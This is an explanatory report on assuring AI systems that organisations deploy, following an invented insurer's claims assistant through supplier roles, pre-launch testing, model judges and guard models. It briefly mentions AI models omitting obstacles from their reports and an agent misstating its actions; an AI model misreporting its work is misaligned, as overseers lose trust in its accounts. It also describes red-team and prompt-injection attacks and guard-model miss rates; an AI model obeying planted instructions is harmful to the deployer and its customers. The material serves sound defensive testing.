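# Safety Tools for Organisations That Deploy AI, and Who Is Responsible for Assuring Deployment

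## What does it mean to deploy an AI system and to assure it?

An organisation deploys an AI system when it uses the system in its own work, on real customers, patients, staff or records. It assures the system when it gathers evidence that the system is safe enough for that use, judges the evidence and reports the result to the people who must rely on it. Most organisations buy a system or build one on a model that another company trained, which makes both tasks harder than if they had made the whole system themselves.

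A model is the trained core of the software, which uses patterns in a large body of data to produce text, images or predictions. A system is the usable product around it. For example, ChatGPT is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models.

The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 European insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, which produces text or other content. Most were still at the trial stage, but they already relied heavily on outside suppliers.

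Suppose one such insurer buys a claims assistant from a software vendor. The assistant runs on a language model that a third company developed. It handles 10,000 customer messages a day and can pay claims of up to £500 without anyone's approval. It counts as an agent because it acts through software tools, in this case by sending payments. Having an agent in use puts this insurer ahead of most real insurers. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the same results, lists only 84 agents, most of them in early development, among 957 uses of generative AI.

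### From the developer to the affected person

The model developer trains the model and decides how to release it. It controls the training data, the safety behaviour built into the model and the timing of updates. It learns from its own tests where the model tends to fail, but it does not know what an insurer's customers will ask.

The application builder, here the vendor, turns the model into a product. It writes the standing instructions, connects the model to policy documents and a payment system, and designs the screen that customers see. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies in this position are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they tailor models for the settings where harm occurs. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) similarly warns that some small British firms that supply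 services directly to customers will lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk.

The deployer, here the insurer, decides whether to use the product, for which customers and within what limits. It knows its policies and past claims better than either supplier does. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, had experience on the deployer's side and listed ways a deployer can influence privacy. These include choosing the vendor and contract terms, deciding which logs to keep and for how long, removing personal details from messages, and setting rules on who can see what. The respondent concluded that deployers carry the primary responsibility for privacy, though this is one person's opinion on one kind of risk.

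Users operate the system or talk to it. They include the customer who types a message and the claims handler who takes over the conversation. An affected person may not be a user. For example, a driver whose car the customer hit may be waiting for the claim to be paid without ever learning that the assistant exists.

Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody in such a chain has a complete picture. A risk can reach the organisation at the end of the chain unnoticed because a supplier keeps what it knows confidential, because the supplier doesn't realise it has created a risk, or because the risk arises only when two companies' parts are combined. Suppose the model follows instructions reliably, and the vendor's software passes it the full text of every attachment that customers send. Each part works as designed, but together they expose the insurer to prompt injection, in which someone plants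 text in a document to make the system follow their instructions instead of its owner's.

### Three meanings of "deployer"

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. This report uses that definition, so the insurer is the deployer. Reed and colleagues use the word for the companies between the developer and the organisation that uses the product, which makes the vendor the deployer and the insurer a "user". They deliberately depart from the Act's vocabulary, which they call unhelpful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading AI companies, counts a company as deploying a system if it makes the system available for direct, economically relevant use by people inside or outside the company. Under that definition, a developer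 that sells its own chatbot is also a deployer.

Because documents use "deployer" differently, "the deployer must test the system" means that the insurer must do the testing in one document and the vendor must do it in another.

| Role | In the example | EU AI Act's term | Term where "deployer" means the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Maker of the language model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Developer |
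| Application builder | Software vendor | Provider of an AI system, or "downstream provider" | Deployer |
| Deployer | Insurer | Deployer | Professional user |
| Affected person | The other driver | Affected person | Recipient |

One organisation can hold several of these roles, and how many the insurer holds depends on how it obtains the system.

### Four ways to deploy

An organisation that buys a finished product, as the invented insurer does, has the least to do. The vendor picks the model, writes the instructions and maintains the product, so the insurer needs few technical staff. This is attractive in an industry where, according to DLA Piper, many firms report a significant shortage of them. But the insurer can see little of how the assistant works. It may not know which model the assistant runs on or when the vendor has switched to another, and it can usually test the assistant only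 by sending messages and reading the replies. It still controls which customers reach the assistant, which records the assistant can read, who steps in when a conversation goes wrong, and whether to switch it off. Real insurers tend to buy finished products for general needs and prefer to build their own for core processes. Claims are a core process, so this insurer has handed over more than many would.

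An insurer that builds its own assistant on a model it reaches through an online interface becomes its own application builder. It writes the instructions, chooses the documents and keeps the logs. Many firms tailor such a system by retrieval, in which the software looks up relevant passages in the firm's own documents and passes them to the model with the customer's question, without changing the model. In the survey, 38% of insurers did this, while 27% used pre-trained models with neither retrieval nor further training. The developer still controls the model, however. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language-model applications, point out that developers change models and their safety layers after release, so a system may have changed since it was last inspected.

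Building a system also changes the insurer's legal position. Under *Article 3*, an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider as well as a deployer. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to examine what that involves in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They considered a hypothetical recruitment system that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The system's builder must document it for regulators, but the model developer holds some of the facts the builder needs. They argue that when those facts are missing, the employer struggles to oversee the system and applicants bear the consequences. Their argument is based on legal analysis and a simplified example, and they did not measure how often the missing information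 causes problems in practice.

Some developers publish their models for download, and the insurer can then run one on its own computers. No developer or vendor can change that model without the insurer's consent, and customers' messages need not go to an outside company. The insurer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on its own data. In the survey, 21% of insurers said they fine-tune at least one model. But an insurer that runs its own model takes over work that a developer or vendor would otherwise do, including security, maintenance and replacing flawed models. Fine-tuning also changes the model that the developer tested, so the developer's results no longer fully apply. Punzi and colleagues note that even open models remain opaque in how they work.

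Any of these arrangements can include giving an agent access to internal systems. Reed and colleagues describe three features that distinguish agents from ordinary text generators: the user sets a goal and the system works out the steps, the system can call on tools and other AI systems, and it acts directly, for instance by making a payment. The insurer might set the goal of settling small claims correctly and leave the assistant to determine whether to ask for a photograph, look up the policy or pay.

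Here, the insurer loses the chance for an employee to reject a recommendation before it takes effect. It can still set permissions, such as the £500 ceiling, but permissions can't control some risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, and argues that limits inside the model work more reliably than separate safeguards from every company that builds on it.

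### Assurance, evaluation, audit and certification

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into three steps. The insurer might first measure how often the assistant misstates a policy, then judge whether that rate is tolerable for claims of this size, and finally tell its board, regulator or customers what the evidence supports. The conclusion applies only to the stated use, so good results on motor claims are weak evidence about life insurance.

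Evaluation is narrower than assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. If the insurer feeds last year's messages to the assistant and marks the answers, it has carried out an evaluation, but nobody has yet decided whether the score is good enough.

In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to establish whether the claims are true or the organisation meets a standard. For example, an auditor could use payment records to check the vendor's claim that the assistant never pays more than £500 without approval. Researchers disagree about how much the term "audit" covers. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, follow business accounting in distinguishing audit from assurance.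 They define an audit as a search for fault that examines outcomes, mostly after launch. Assurance also covers the process by which people build and run the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. They concede that other researchers call all of this auditing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* includes company practices and continuous monitoring in its audits. The narrower definition is clearer for a deployer, and it makes an audit one source of evidence for assurance.

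Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a product, process, organisation or person meets set requirements. It therefore depends on having standards; as the UK government puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A certificate covers only what its requirements cover. If the vendor is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, the insurer learns that the vendor has orderly procedures, but not how often the assistant misreads a claim for flood damage.

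Britain is still some way from certifying the people who assure AI systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) described technical standards for AI as still developing, excluded the certification of AI products from its scope and gave priority to assurance practitioners' skills. The trade association techUK reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that, by June 2026, a new consortium had the job of drafting a code of ethics and a skills framework to prepare for a future certification scheme.

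### Why a well-tested model can fail in use

The insurer cannot simply adopt the model developer's test results as its own, even if the developer tested the model thoroughly and published good results. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it an "abstraction error" to treat a test of one component in isolation as a judgement on the whole.

The setting determines which errors matter. A model that occasionally invents a detail may be acceptable for drafting advertisements, but in a claims department, an invented exclusion can lead the insurer to refuse a repair that the policy covers. Volume also matters, since an error rate of one in a thousand means ten wrong replies a day if the model sends 10,000. If each wrong reply led to a mistaken payment of £500, the insurer would lose £5,000 a day, or about £1.8 million a year, not counting the losses to customers whose valid claims were refused.

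Chaturvedi and colleagues use a small calculation to show that even a technical check depends on where a system is deployed. Software can score a reply from 0 to 1 by how far a set of reference documents supports it, and hold the reply back if the score, *g*, is below a threshold, *τ*, chosen for that deployment. In their medical example, the documents support three of a reply's four claims, so *g* = 0.75. The reply goes to a person for review if *τ* is 0.85, but is sent without review if *τ* is 0.70. The right threshold depends on how serious a false statement would be compared with a false alarm, which cannot be determined by testing the model alone.

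Everything that the vendor and the insurer add to the model can also fail. The assistant may retrieve last year's policy wording and quote it accurately. The payment tool may pay twice because a customer sent the same message twice. Procedures can fail too. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who approve an AI system's suggestions will eventually stop exercising their own judgement and rubber-stamp them. Testing the model on its own would miss all three faults, because none of them is in the model.

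The reasoning is sound, but direct evidence from working systems is limited. Chaturvedi and colleagues rated 28 of the 122 studies in their review as high quality, and they describe the literature as largely simulations and conceptual work.

So the insurer has to assure a system that it only partly controls. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that software suppliers have in some settings made end-users responsible for managing risk, which works badly when those users lack practical control. What can the insurer itself do to test, limit and monitor the assistant? And what should it be able to expect from the vendor and the model developer?

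## How can a deployer test a system before launch?

An insurer's first step is to list every AI system in use, because it can't test systems it doesn't know about. The list should include chatbots that employees have signed up for on their own and AI features that suppliers have added to older software. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends such an inventory. The entry for the claims assistant would give its purpose, the vendor, the underlying model if the vendor will name it, the records it can read, the payments it can make and the manager who can switch it off.

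Few organisations can test everything thoroughly, so the insurer then ranks the uses by the harm they could do. One method comes from the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines for applications built on large language models (LLMs) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA assesses the severity and likelihood of harm separately. Severity rises if the system works in a high-stakes field, affects vulnerable people, faces the public or connects to other systems. Likelihood rises if nobody checks the output, if there is too much of it to check properly, if users can type whatever they like, or if fine-tuning may have weakened the model's safeguards.

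The claims assistant ranks high on most of these counts. A tool that summarises internal meeting minutes ranks low even if it runs on the same model, so the insurer should rank uses rather than models.

Rating the risks of an AI use can be difficult. In late 2024, volunteers from 21 Australian government agencies tried out the Digital Transformation Agency's draft tool for assessing AI uses, according to the agency's *Findings and recommendations*. More than half of the survey responses rated the assessment useful, according to its *Context, data and rationale*, but participants found it challenging to rate the risks.

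### Singapore's pilot

One of the most detailed public accounts of deployers testing their systems comes from Singapore. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They brought together 17 organisations with generative AI applications and 16 firms that specialise in testing them. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not only the model.

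AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) calls all 17 organisations deployers, but five of them had built products for business clients to deploy, which makes them application builders, or "providers" under the EU AI Act. Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users, so most of this testing came later than is ideal.

The applications mainly did office work. Fifteen summarised text, 13 answered questions using passages retrieved from a set of documents, 12 extracted data from documents and 10 held conversations. Only three used a language model to direct an agent. Twelve applications served staff and five served outsiders. In 12 cases, the output went through a person before it took effect.

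Each deployer chose the risks it cared about most. At least 15 gave priority to inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers. At least nine named breaches of rules specific to their use, and at least nine named unsafe content. The setting influenced the choice. A recruitment firm worried about bias, the owner of a Malaysian customer-service chatbot worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities, and a bank worried about emails that broke the rules on investment advice.

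The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with fixed answers or marking criteria. A public benchmark can show whether a chatbot produces hate speech, but not whether it answers correctly from a company's own documents. Most testers used test cases made for the particular application, and often added simulated conversations or red-teaming. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable data. Human reviewers graded results for 13 pairs and model judges for 14, or the reverse (the foundation's table and text swap the two figures). About half also used fixed rules written in code.

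Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred cases. The foundation drew four recommendations from the exercise:

- Test what matters in the particular setting.
- Don't expect suitable test data to exist already.
- Check the steps inside the application as well as its final output.
- Use model judges, but with skill and caution.

It also found that organisations underestimate how much time their own experts must give at every stage.

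The pilot shows what deployers can do in a few weeks and where they struggle. The foundation never asked to see the test results, so the pilot gives no failure rates for the 17 applications.

The same limit applies to the pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025 and gives participants up to three months to finish. Under the rules in IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results are shared only between the deployer and the tester, and participants publish only an account of their methods. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) notes that taking part does not bring regulatory approval.

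AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, when Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. That total evidently includes the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The newer cases include hiring and accounting agents, a chatbot that gives children emotional support, and an internal chatbot tested in Thai, English and mixtures of the two. Three organisations from the pilot, among them Changi General Hospital, came back with another application.

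### Writing down what counts as failure

The insurer has to define a bad answer before anyone runs a test. Even familiar measures can be defined in more than one way. "Faithfulness", for instance, can mean that the source documents support everything in a reply, or only that they don't contradict it. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the policy pays for a hire car for 14 days, but the policy doesn't mention hire cars. The reply fails only under the stricter meaning, which is surely the one an insurer wants.

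Averages can mislead too. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a score that weights every fact in a medical summary equally. A summary could score well and still give the wrong number of polyps, which may make the whole summary useless.

IMDA advises setting the pass mark before testing, so that nobody moves it after seeing the results. A later change needs evidence and a written reason. For severe or irreversible harm it recommends "hard gates", where even rare failures are unacceptable. In other cases, it may be enough to compare the system with, for example, the staff who did the job before or its own previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialised advice, calls for investigation whatever the overall score.

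The insurer's list might forbid payments above £500 without approval, forbid disclosure of another customer's records, and allow misstatements of cover in fewer than one reply in 1,000. It should also limit needless refusals, because an assistant that declines every awkward question would pass the other three tests but be useless.

### Building test cases from the real task

The insurer's best source of test cases is its own past claims. It can take last year's messages, remove personal details and ask experienced handlers to record the correct outcome for each. It should then add rare but costly situations. If there are too few past records, a language model can write more cases from the policy documents, but experts need to check them.

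Specialised fields show why that check matters. The testing firm Resaro examined a legal research assistant for the Singapore Academy of Law in the sandbox. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* explains that newer decisions can supersede older case law, and that a small change in a question's framing can change the correct answer. A general-purpose test generator misses both problems. If the question leaves out a fact the answer depends on, the grader can mark a good reply wrong.

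Changi General Hospital, which took part in the pilot, used an application to read colonoscopy and tissue sample reports, extract eight facts, such as the number of polyps, and recommend follow-up under a US medical guideline. The hospital had been checking the application with an off-the-shelf score for summaries, but doubted that the score was reliable enough. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consultancy SoftServe added more specific checks and compared them with that score.

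Staff and medical experts first recorded the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised reports. SoftServe compared the application's eight facts with the recorded facts, then compared the recommendations. It also wrote the guideline as a short program to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted. SoftServe used ordinary code rather than a model judge for the comparisons, and the exercise took about 30 hours in total.

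Sometimes the application reached the right recommendation from wrong facts. Several findings can each justify the same follow-up, so an error in one may not change the result. A test of the final answer alone would have passed those cases, yet the same misreading could lead to the wrong recommendation for another patient. The insurer could face the same problem if its assistant approved a valid claim after misreading the date of the accident. SoftServe also warned that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones, and suggested checking 1,000.

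A well-known hospital case from before the current generation of AI suggests that the insurer can't avoid this work by relying on the vendor's accuracy figure. Epic, a US supplier of patient-record software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

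The researchers measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

Such figures depend on how the tester defines the illness, which patients are in the sample, and whether predictions count if doctors have already begun treatment. A supplier can therefore report its test results honestly and still give a hospital the wrong idea of how well the system will perform there. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

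### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the assistant handles 300 test messages without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The insurer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 messages a day, there could still be up to about 100 failures daily.

For other sample sizes there is a shortcut: after *n* cases with no failures, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

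| Test cases, none failed | Failure rate could still be as high as | Possible failures a day at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

IMDA suggests testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of that size will expose common faults, but they are far too small to show that a system meets the insurer's limit of one misstatement in 1,000.

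IMDA also repeats a mistaken figure from a guest article that a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote for the pilot report. According to the article, catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That many prompts would give only about a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000.

The arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the messages customers will send. If a model writes ten paraphrases of each of 30 messages, the insurer has 300 prompts but may have little more evidence than the original 30 would give. Running each message several times is worthwhile because a language model can give different answers to the same question, but this measures consistency and doesn't test new situations.

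A good overall result can also rest on very few of the cases that matter. If only 15 of the 300 messages concern floods and the test finds no failures, the true failure rate on flood claims could still be as high as about 18%. The upper limit rises quickly once failures appear. Three failures in 300 messages is an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%.

### Attacking the system

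A sample of ordinary messages includes few from determined fraudsters, so a deployer can also use a red team to attack the system deliberately. For the claims assistant, the team might hide instructions in a repair invoice, pose as a manager who authorises a payment, or build up a false story over 20 messages. The team needs people who know insurance fraud as well as people who know how to manipulate language models.

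AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes an automated test of Changi Airport's public chatbot, AskMax, in the pilot. The French firm PRISM Eval sent the chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activity and manipulation. The firm's software wrote an attack, then used each reply to refine the next one. A model scored each reply from −2, for complete refusal, to +4, for full and detailed harmful information. A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

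PRISM Eval could report how many steps an attack needed on average, but there is no agreed threshold for when a public chatbot is robust enough, so the airport had to judge the result against its own expectations. The airport also couldn't convert the result into a daily failure rate, because travellers asking about check-in don't behave like software that searches for weaknesses.

Guardrails AI tested the same chatbot on more ordinary user behaviour by simulating about 100 conversations on each topic, based on the airport's own information. It looked for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals, and the results led the team to change its priorities midway. Even if all 100 conversations on a topic were clean, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, although the case study describes these samples as statistically robust.

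Public collections of attacks are a useful starting point. The British firm Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that uses an agent to check suspected scams, with 300 samples from one collection and 100 prompts from another. It then added 386 prompts written by people, including doctored content and small changes in the style of real scams. According to IMDA, these tailored attacks were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate. The testers also knew how the agent passed work from one step to the next, which helped them refine their attacks. An insurer that buys a finished product may have to negotiate for that information.

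Anyone testing an agent has to check its actions as well as its replies. An agent can tell a customer that it has refused a claim when it has already paid it. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise by several governments and also warns against tests that check only the final answer.

### Grading the answers

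Code can check some results without any judgement, such as whether each payment is within the £500 limit, and it will produce the same result every time. It is harder to write a rule for whether a reply explains an exclusion correctly. A claims expert can decide, but reading thousands of replies takes weeks, so many testers use a model judge, which is a second model given the question, the reply and written marking instructions.

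The marks an insurer gets from a model judge may differ from those an expert would give. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with dietitians and mental-health experts. When asked which of two answers was better overall, the experts agreed with the judges 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Choosing at random would produce agreement about half the time.

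*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a medical test from OpenAI, gave a more favourable result. Physicians wrote specific criteria for good answers, and the judge only had to decide whether a reply met each one. As the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas.

The two studies suggest that a judge does better with narrow questions than when asked for an overall verdict, though they used different models and tasks, and OpenAI was assessing its own model. Guardrails AI used narrow questions at Changi Airport, where its judge for invented facts split each reply into separate claims and looked for a source for each. The firm still needed three or four rounds of adjustment before its judges matched the airport's criteria. IMDA adds that judges can favour longer answers and change their verdicts between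 runs.

If the insurer knows how often its judge errs, it can correct for the errors. Suppose experts grade a sample of the same replies and find that the judge catches 90% of bad answers and passes 97% of good ones. The judge then flags 5% of all answers. Those flags mix real failures with false alarms, so the flagged share equals 0.90 × *p* plus 0.03 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the true failure rate. Solving for *p* gives:

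*p* = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87 ≈ 2.3%

On a day with 10,000 replies, the judge would flag 500, but most of those (293) would be good answers and only 207 would be bad. It would also miss another 23 bad answers. The flagged share of 5% is therefore more than double the true rate of bad answers, which is 2.3%.

The correction depends on how accurately the expert sample measures the judge's error rates. If the judge actually passes 96% of good answers rather than 97%, the estimate halves to about 1.2%, and if it passes 98%, the estimate rises to 3.4%. To measure the judge's pass rate on good answers to within one percentage point, the insurer's experts would have to grade roughly 1,100 of them, plus enough bad answers to measure how many the judge catches. They should grade a fresh sample whenever the judge, its instructions or the kind of case changes, because the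 old error rates may no longer hold. A corrected average doesn't help with the hard gates, where one failure matters, so a person should read every flagged reply there.

### Open testing tools

The insurer can use existing software for some of its tests. Moonshot, a free tool from the AI Verify Foundation, connects to an application, sends it a chosen number of prompts from a ready-made set and collects the replies. In the example in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, an AI model scores the replies for leaks of sensitive data, and Moonshot converts the score into a grade from A to E. The user can also download the detailed results, which are more useful than the grade because they show which prompts failed, even when the grade is an A.

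Moonshot's ready-made tests follow the Starter Kit but can lag behind it. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and hostile prompts. Version 1.0 of the Starter Kit, from January 2026, adds bias in decision-making. IMDA leaves fuller methods for testing agents to later versions.

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, requires more work from its users but is more flexible. A tester writes code that specifies the test cases, the procedure the system should follow and the scoring method. Inspect runs the cases, can give an agent tools inside an isolated environment, and records each step so that the tester can see where a run went wrong. The insurer could use it to send the assistant a forged invoice and check whether a dummy payment system received an order. Neither tool includes information about what the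 insurer's policies cover, so the insurer's own experts still have to supply the cases and the right answers.

### Deciding whether to launch

The team now compares the results with the limits it wrote down earlier. IMDA warns against relying on this comparison alone, since a system that is right 99% of the time may do something dangerous in the remaining 1%. Someone also has to read the failures, because a single payment to a fraudster is unacceptable even if ten clumsy but accurate replies may be tolerable. Some apparent failures will turn out to be the judge's mistakes.

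If the vendor fixes the faults, the insurer should test again with some cases the vendor hasn't seen, because the vendor may have tuned the instructions to the messages in the first test. SoftServe raised the possibility of such over-fitting at Changi General Hospital, but said it would need further investigation.

Even thorough testing leaves some questions open. Tests on last year's messages can't show how the assistant will handle new kinds of storm damage or fraud. Tests in a copy of the system reveal little about whether claims handlers will still read the assistant's suggestions carefully after six months. The vendor may also replace the model the week after launch, and the team would then need to test again.

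The insurer can still choose a limited launch. It might begin with 100 simple motor claims a day and have a handler approve every payment. Even if every reply in the first month were correct, those roughly 3,000 real cases would support a failure rate below about 0.1% only for claims of that kind. They would not show how the assistant behaves once it can pay without a handler's approval.

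## How can a deployer limit what a live system does?

The insurer can limit what the assistant does, for example by having a handler approve every payment in the first month. Testing always leaves some failures undiscovered, and a limit can keep those failures small. The insurer can choose among eight main kinds of limit.

| Limit | In the claims assistant | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | "Quote the policy wording when you refuse a claim" | Careless or off-topic replies |
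| Guard model | A second model screens messages and replies | Fraudulent messages, abusive or leaking replies |
| Restricted data and tools | Access to one customer's file at a time | Leaks, and actions outside the job |
| Separate identity | The assistant's own account in the payment system | Actions nobody can trace, powers borrowed from staff |
| Isolated environment | Attachments open on a machine with no network access | Malicious files that reach other systems |
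| Spending cap | £500 a payment | Large losses from one mistake |
| Human approval | A handler confirms anything above the cap | Mistakes that are hard to reverse |
| Off switch | A manager disables the assistant's account | A failure that keeps repeating |

Instructions and guard models work only if a model interprets text correctly, and human approval works only if the person pays attention. Ordinary software can enforce the other limits however the model responds to its input.

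### Instructions to the model

The vendor writes standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. For example, the vendor might instruct the assistant to hand over to a person whenever a customer mentions an injury. Instructions cost little, and the vendor can change them in an afternoon without retraining the model.

Instructions can also make up for a fault in the model. In two tests described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An insurance vendor could similarly tell its assistant to list every attachment it couldn't open.

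OpenAI had an advantage, though, because it built both the model and Codex and knew from its own tests what to correct. A vendor that uses another company's model has to find the fault itself or hear about it from the developer. The correction also applies only inside Codex, so a company that uses the same model through another product has to write its own correction.

### Guard models

A guard model checks a customer's message before it reaches the assistant, or the assistant's reply before it reaches the customer, and labels it, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". The application then blocks text labelled unsafe or sends it to a person.

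Suppose 50 of the insurer's 10,000 daily messages are harmful, for instance because they contain a forged invoice or planted instructions. A filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950. It raises about 145 alerts, of which 45 are real, and misses 5 harmful messages. More than two-thirds of the alerts are false because harmless messages are so much more common than harmful ones.

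The £500 cap applies even to payments triggered by messages the filter misses, so if each missed message leads to one payment, the day's loss is at most £2,500. If the filter missed twice as many messages, the maximum loss would be £5,000. With the original filter and a £5,000 cap, it would be £25,000.

The 90% figure can be checked against *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Some prompts were harmless, and the rest were attempts to obtain harmful content, often disguised. The table applies the results for four of the guards to the insurer's messages.

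| Filter | Harmful caught | Harmless wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Harmful missed a day | Maximum daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 1% | 100 | 5 | £2,500 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82% | 8.8% | 876 | 9 | £4,500 |
| WildGuard-7B | 78% | 8.2% | 816 | 11 | £5,500 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32% | 4.1% | 408 | 34 | £17,000 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 22% | 2.7% | 269 | 39 | £19,500 |

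These are illustrations, because none of the guards was trained to recognise insurance fraud and few of the test prompts resembled it. Small differences between the guards deserve little weight, because the study ran each prompt only once and its breakdown of prompts by source adds up to 1,545 instead of 1,445.

Young found a much larger difference between prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard overall, classified 91% of the public prompts correctly but only 34% of the new ones. Harmful requests phrased as ordinary business enquiries were the hardest, with a 97% error rate across all the guards, though there were only 28 of them. Developers may have trained their guards on the public prompts, but Young could not establish this. The new prompts may also have been unusually hard, since they used styles of attack that Young expected to succeed.

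False alarm rates vary just as widely from one test to another. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a new computer chip whose makers also built their own guards, compared four public guard models on 72,229 items in six languages. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless content, and the other three flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, Llama Guard 4 flagged only 0.1% of a different set of harmless prompts. It detected between 49% and 100% of attacks, depending on the type. At the insurer, Llama Guard 4 would raise about 10 false alarms a day at the 0.1% rate and 677 at the 6.8% rate.

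A guard can look too lenient in one test and too strict in another. ShieldGemma-9B let most harmful prompts through in Young's test. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, the ShieldGemma models were among those that blocked far too much safe content. Published error rates depend heavily on the test material, so the insurer needs to measure a guard on a sample of its own messages. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) gives the same warning about its own filter.

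The insurer must also decide what to do when a guard gives no verdict. Two of the guards in Young's test answered harmful requests instead of classifying them, one in 11% of its responses and the other in 14%. For a payment request, the safer rule is to hold the message unless the guard clearly passes it.

Guards can work badly together if they don't share information. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, built a system that checks the request, looks up documents and then checks the reply against them. When the final check ran without the documents, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. A guard at the insurer likewise needs the relevant policy passage to recognise an invented exclusion.

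### Prompt injection

Traditional software can keep commands separate from data. A language model receives both as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a repair invoice for an instruction. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, with partial success.

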